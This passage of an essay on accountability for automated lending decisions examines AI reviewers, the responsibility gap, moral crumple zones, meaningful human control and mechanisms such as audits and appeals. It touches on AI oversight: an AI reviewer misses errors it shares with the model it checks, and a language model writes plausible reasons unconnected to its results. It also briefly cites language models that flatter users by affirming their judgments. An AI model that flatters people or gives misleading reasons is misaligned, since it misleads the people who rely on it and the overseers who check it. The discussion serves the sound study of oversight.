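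Shared errors are therefore a strong reason to have people check a sample of decisions without seeing the machine's answers, but a weak reason to have a person approve every decision. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that judges share. The bank could ask several experienced officers to decide 500 past applications from the files alone, and treat their agreed answers as correct. The lending model would be wrong on about 40 of the 500. If the AI reviewer had accepted 24 of those 40, the bank would know that the reviewer catches 40% of the model's errors, whatever its overall score.

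## Who answers when no person reviews the decision

Suppose an AI reviewer catches 40% of a lending model's errors, and one of the errors it misses is the refusal of a loan to the man who scored 640. No loan officer read his file, because the bank has given that job to the AI reviewer. He wants an explanation and, if the refusal was wrong, a remedy.

### What an AI reviewer can supply

Accountability in Bovens's sense has four parts: information, questioning, judgment and possible consequences. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, uses much the same definition and finds it in Magna Carta. Under the 1215 charter, the barons of England were to elect 25 of their own. Any four of the 25 could bring a complaint to the king and demand that he put it right. If he didn't, the 25 could use force.

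Kun thinks much of today's AI is unaccountable but could become accountable. He thinks the real purpose of accountability is better behaviour in future, so he adds to its usual parts a final step in which developers update the AI.

| Part | What the AI reviewer can supply | What needs a person or organisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | A log of the application, score, model version and result, with written reasons | Why the bank bought the reviewer and what it knew about the errors |
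| Questioning | Answers about this file, and a new result if a fact changes | Answers about the cut-off, the tests and the budget |
| Judgment | Nothing, since it can't be the judge of its own conduct | A regulator, court or ombudsman |
| Consequences | A corrected model | A fine, compensation or a dismissal |

The AI reviewer may provide better information about how a decision was made than the officer would. The pilots in the flight experiment "remembered" cues that had never appeared, whereas a log records what the software received. A regulator can also rerun the man's file with one fact changed, such as whether he has paid an old bill, and see whether the result changes. This test is less reliable with an officer, because she will remember her first answer.

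The AI reviewer's written reasons deserve less trust because a language model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with the result. Rerunning the file is one way to check them.

Imposing consequences is the hardest part of accountability, because a regulator can penalise only the bank, not its AI reviewer. Singh and colleagues note that the GDPR lets regulators fine an organisation up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. A bank that fears such a fine has a reason to test its AI reviewer before using it.

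If sanctions exist to improve future behaviour, there is a good argument for retraining the model, which may do this more directly than fining anybody. But the bank still has to decide what counts as an error and pay for the work. If retraining were the only consequence, the bank would also have little reason to prevent the first error, and the man would still have no loan. Kun himself has the forum question "a responsible party" about the AI, so his view is less radical than his title might suggest.

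The accountable party also needs to be able to explain the decision. The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers with a company's secret algorithm, which estimated their effect on pupils' test scores. It used the ratings in decisions about dismissals and merit pay. According to Kun, neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software reached a rating, so although the district had people in charge throughout, they couldn't have explained one. The teachers won in court about a decade after the district introduced the algorithm.

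### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would cause harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. His argument can be set out in six premises:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible only for what she controls, so she must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. If a candle burns a house down, the person who lit it is responsible. If the candle explodes, its maker is.
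3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Such a machine learns partly by making mistakes, so its maker can't remove them all beforehand.
5. Often nobody can supervise it, because it works too fast, has information the operator lacks, or does a job for which no expert is available.
6. Society won't give these machines up.

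In one of his examples, the lifts in an office tower learn from its traffic. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great expense. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lifts will get better on average, but it could not have predicted that wait.

The bank's case fits premises 3 and 5 badly. A bank can keep its models fixed between updates and test the exact version it uses. Matthias considers having an expert check every result, but rejects this for a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. A lack of experts doesn't excuse the bank, because it has loan officers available and chose to do without them.

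Premise 3 holds in a weaker form, since nobody can predict what the AI reviewer will do with a particular file. But the people who chose it can know roughly how often it will fail. If tests show that the two models together wrongly refuse 20 of every 1,000 applicants, the risk manager knows to expect about that many wrongful refusals, even though she doesn't know that this man will be one of them.

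Matthias anticipates this reply in a footnote, where he writes that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best, that is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't settle who is responsible. He is right about the guarantee, but a risk manager who has that figure knows what she is choosing. Similarly, a bus company that knows one in 50 of its buses has faulty brakes can't excuse a crash by saying it didn't know which bus had them.

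The risk manager may be able to defend the change, for example if loan officers used to wrongly refuse 30 applicants in 1,000. She is answerable for the choice either way because, according to Loi and Spielkamp, delegating a task to a machine is still the person's own action.

The other main reply is that an organisation can be liable even if no individual was at fault. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. A court can order the bank to pay, and a regulator can make it explain the decision, without finding anyone to blame. He makes a similar point when he notes that taxes and insurance spread the cost of accidents that were nobody's fault.

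If the bank tested its models carefully and a new kind of error still occurred, perhaps nobody deserves blame, as with many accidents. But a bank that never tests its models can also say that nobody foresaw the error. The law would have to treat the failure to test as a fault, or banks could most easily avoid blame by not testing.

### Blame for the nearest person

In practice, people often blame someone, but it may be the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. As the person nearest to the technology, the operator protects it by taking the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent.

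In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no gauge that measured the water level directly. The operators judged the level from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. But the plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

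Safety rules can make such blame almost automatic. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. A bank with an approved model and a trained loan officer could use the same reasoning to blame the officer for every bad refusal. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI agents, whose users are told to check the output but given almost no means of doing so.

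The person nearest the failure is sometimes at fault. The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash was reportedly watching television. But Elish points out that the software had misidentified the pedestrian, and that the car's own automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Within days of the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not the company.

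If a loan officer is there mainly to absorb blame, removing her might make it clearer who is responsible. The Therac-25, a radiation machine from the 1980s, offers some support. In six known accidents, it gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had not delivered the dose. Only patients' complaints of pain could alert the technicians, and the blame went to the manufacturer. However, Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the cause. The delay may have protected the technicians from blame as much as their lack of control did.

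Blame can also shift to the people who encounter an automated system. Other drivers ran into the back of Google's self-driving test cars surprisingly often and took the blame. Elish suggests that the cars may have been slower or more cautious than those drivers expected. Robodebt involved no officer in most cases, and recipients had to disprove their own debts. The bank might likewise tell the man who scored 640 that he should have uploaded proof that he had paid his bill.

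Removing the officer therefore makes accountability clearer only if the bank says who answers in her place. A risk manager could openly take on that responsibility. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so ignore an AI's advice just when it would help them most. He thinks decision makers who know this about themselves should commit in advance to following the AI, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. If the risk manager signed such a commitment for the whole bank, there would be little doubt about whose decision it was.

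### Control without approving each decision

Someone who answers for a system should also have some control over it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons and sets two conditions for such control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. The second, tracing, requires that its behaviour can be traced back to at least one person who understands what it can do and knows that others may fairly hold her responsible for its effects. Neither condition requires anyone to approve individual decisions.

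Loi and Spielkamp use similar conditions and give an example of each failing. A woman joins a social network because all her friends use it, but its algorithm maximises the time she spends looking at her screen, so it responds to the company's reasons and not to hers. A man on a dating app has unknowingly joined an experiment that gives him the worst match the app can find. The woman it picks turns out to be right for him because she meets none of his misguided criteria. He gets what he wanted but has no control over the app, since he would have rejected her if he had understood how it chose her.

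To test tracking in the loan pipeline, the bank must state its reasons. It presumably wants to lend to people who will repay, obey discrimination law and take account of facts the score has missed, such as a debt the applicant has since paid. An AI reviewer might take account of the repaid debt if it reads the man's letter and bank statements, but it can't if it sees only the score and the form.

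The bank could take 200 past refusals that depended on an unpaid debt, add proof of payment to each, and count how many results change. Then it could change only the applicant's first name and count again. If the proof changes 150 results and the new name changes 12, the AI reviewer responds to a good reason in 75% of the files and to a bad one in 6%.

Tracing is harder to satisfy because the supplier's engineers, who understand the AI reviewer, may know little about the bank's customers. The risk manager knows the customers but may have read only the sales material about the AI reviewer.

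| Arrangement | Does it respond to the right reasons? | Does it trace back to someone who understands it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A loan officer with 90 seconds per file | Seldom, because she has no time to read the evidence | Doubtful, because she understands lending but not the model |
| An AI reviewer that the bank bought and never tested | Possibly, but nobody knows | No |
| An AI reviewer that the risk manager has tested on old files and can switch off | Mostly, for the kinds of case she tested | Yes |

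So the bank could have more control over its decisions after replacing the officer. But the two conditions don't specify how much control is enough. A court might reject an AI reviewer that responds to first names in 6% of files, even if the bank accepts it. Control also isn't the same as accountability, since the risk manager could understand the system perfectly and still refuse to explain it to the man.

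### Is there a right to a human decision?

The applicant might object even to a system that the bank controls well, because no person considered his application. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq argues against a general right to have a person decide. He examines four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the worry that machines don't treat people as individuals, and harm to others. He concludes that none justifies it. He would instead give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", a standard that would include concerns about fair procedure, privacy and discrimination.

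Human decisions share many of the faults people find in machines. A loan officer also judges applicants by how much they resemble earlier ones, and may not know her real reason for disliking an application. Under Huq's proposal, an applicant could demand evidence that the bank had tested its models properly, which might be more useful to him than having a loan officer sign off on the decision.

The usual reply is based on dignity. Refusing someone means passing judgment on them, and respect seems to require a judge who can understand what the refusal means to them and be persuaded by what they say. On this view, even a correct refusal can wrong someone if nobody listened to them.

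Loi and Spielkamp add a political argument that a democratic government owes its citizens an account of its decisions, whether or not giving one improves them. They imagine a company whose software follows sounder principles than the government asked for. The public benefits, but officials don't understand the software well enough to explain what the government is doing.

These are good reasons for a right to be heard, but weaker reasons for requiring a human signature on every first decision. An officer who spends 90 seconds on a file isn't really listening either. Similarly, a British parliamentary committee wrote in September 2026 that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, reports that the committee wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to form their own view. His three tests of human involvement are contestability,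 controllability and authority.

A general right to a human decision could also lead to more errors. In the earlier example with the 5% model, having an officer check every file raised the number of errors from 50 to 54 per 1,000 applications. Some of the people wrongly refused as a result might have preferred the machine. An optional human appeal avoids most of this problem, because only those who want a person get one. The case for a compulsory human decision is stronger for a prison sentence than for a €10 phone contract, because the judgment is much more serious.

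### Five alternatives to reviewing every case

If nobody reviews each decision, other arrangements have to supply the parts of accountability.

| Mechanism | What it supplies | Main cost | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision provenance | Information | Keeping records and sharing them between companies | Nobody reads them |
| Independent audit | Information, and judgment on the whole system | Specialists and access to the models | The questions are too narrow, or nothing follows from the answers |
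| Named responsible officer | Someone to question and, if necessary, penalise | Senior staff time and slower launches | She has the title but can't stop the system |
| Strict liability | Consequences | Compensation and insurance, which customers partly pay for | Few people claim, and the company pays without explaining |
| Human appeal | Questioning, and judgment on one case | Staff time for each appeal | Few people appeal, or staff defer to the machine |

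**Decision provenance** began as a record of data flows. In *Towards an accountable Internet of Things*, Norval, Cobbe and Singh (2021) extend it to organisations' choices, such as which data they used and how they tested a model. They call the result reviewability.

Suppose a broker typed the man's income as £3,200 instead of £32,000, a credit agency calculated his score from it, and the bank's AI reviewer accepted the score. Even a simple record of which company sent what to whom would show an investigator where to look. Norval and colleagues stress that records must suit their users, because a log that helps a technical auditor may mean nothing to an applicant. The companies would also have to agree on a format and protect the personal data and trade secrets in it. Even then, people may not act on what is recorded, as with Robodebt, which began when legal advice against it was already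 on file.

**An independent audit** can find patterns that can't be seen in any single file. Kun gives the example of pymetrics, a company whose software screened job candidates. Outside researchers checked whether it kept its promise to follow the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If a bank approved 60% of one group, for example, it would have to approve at least 48% of every other. Pymetrics passed the audit, in which the researchers examined the code with the company's help and gave it 30 days to fix any problems before they published.

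That audit was careful, but it tested only the company's own definition of fairness, not whether the software chose good employees. Kun also repeats a warning about "audit-washing", in which a powerful company uses an audit to look accountable. He suggests a neutral testing body that companies pay for, like the laboratories that check whether networking equipment from different makers works together. Such a body would depend on the industry for its income, so a regulator should probably choose which companies it tests and what it asks.

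**A named officer** gives the forum someone to question. FedScoop's opinion article *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* argues that somebody must have the power to suspend a system, order further review and accept responsibility when it fails. British banks must already name senior managers responsible for important functions. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises them, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to oversee a supplier properly during a disastrous move to a new computer system.

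At the bank in the example, this officer could be the risk manager, who would also be well placed to write the kind of justification Green wants before a system goes into use. But if the sales director can overrule her, she becomes a moral crumple zone, blamed for decisions she couldn't control. She needs the power to switch off the AI reviewer without permission from anyone whose bonus depends on its use.

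**Strict liability** makes a company pay for harm without proof that it was careless. It is the most direct answer to the responsibility gap because it applies whether or not anyone could have predicted the error. Kun mentions robotics researcher Kate Darling's suggestion that the law could learn from how societies treat animals and their owners. In many countries, even a careful owner must pay for the injuries a dangerous animal causes.

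This makes the bank more careful only if enough people claim. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses 200 people a year, at an average cost to each of £400. A better AI reviewer would cost £30,000 a year and prevent half of these errors. If everyone claimed, the reviewer would save the bank £40,000 in compensation and be worth buying. If one in ten claimed, it would save only £4,000. A regulator could solve this by charging the bank for errors that an audit finds, whether or not anyone has claimed.

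Someone also has to show that a refusal was wrong and how it harmed the applicant, which is harder than proving a physical injury such as a dog bite. The EU's 2024 directive on defective products extends strict liability to software, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it probably wouldn't help an applicant who was refused a loan.

**A human appeal** is the only one of the five mechanisms that lets the man put his case to somebody who can change the result. As the insurance and moderation cases showed, most people don't appeal, so appeals can't correct most errors. They also depend on the other mechanisms. Without a record of the data, the person who hears his appeal may never find the mistyped income, and without a named officer, she has nobody to tell that the broker's figures are unreliable.

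Some people would leave the judging to the market. Kun discusses a book by Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato, who want developers to be free to release AI without permission and then improve it in response to customers. He compares this to a king who tells his barons to leave England if they think he plunders too much. Relying on the market would work even less well for the man who scored 640, because he never became a customer and other banks may reject him too if they use similar models.

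### The people around the system

All these mechanisms rely on somebody noticing that something is wrong, and people often notice by talking to each other. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people than on one person's relationship with a machine. She discusses the relationships that professionals who use a system have with each other, with its developers, and with the people their decisions affect.

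Banks worries that AI will weaken the first kind. A professional who gets a precise-looking score or a fluent answer from AI has less reason to ask a colleague, and may get used to AI agreeing with them. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than people did. She also wants professionals and developers to choose data and monitor models together, since developers tend to see the work from their own point of view.

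According to this theory, replacing human reviewers causes a loss that the earlier arithmetic leaves out. Loan officers who discuss odd cases might realise that the model keeps refusing fruit pickers with steady seasonal work, and tell the people who built it. If the bank replaces all of them with an AI reviewer, it loses those conversations as well as their corrections. The essay doesn't measure how much such conversations improve decisions, and in some offices they may mostly spread bad habits.

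The bank could keep some of this by having its appeals staff meet the developers every month to go through the refusals the staff had reversed. But talking isn't enough, as NaviHealth's employees found when they complained about a physician. Someone at the bank's meetings would need the authority to change the model or switch it off.
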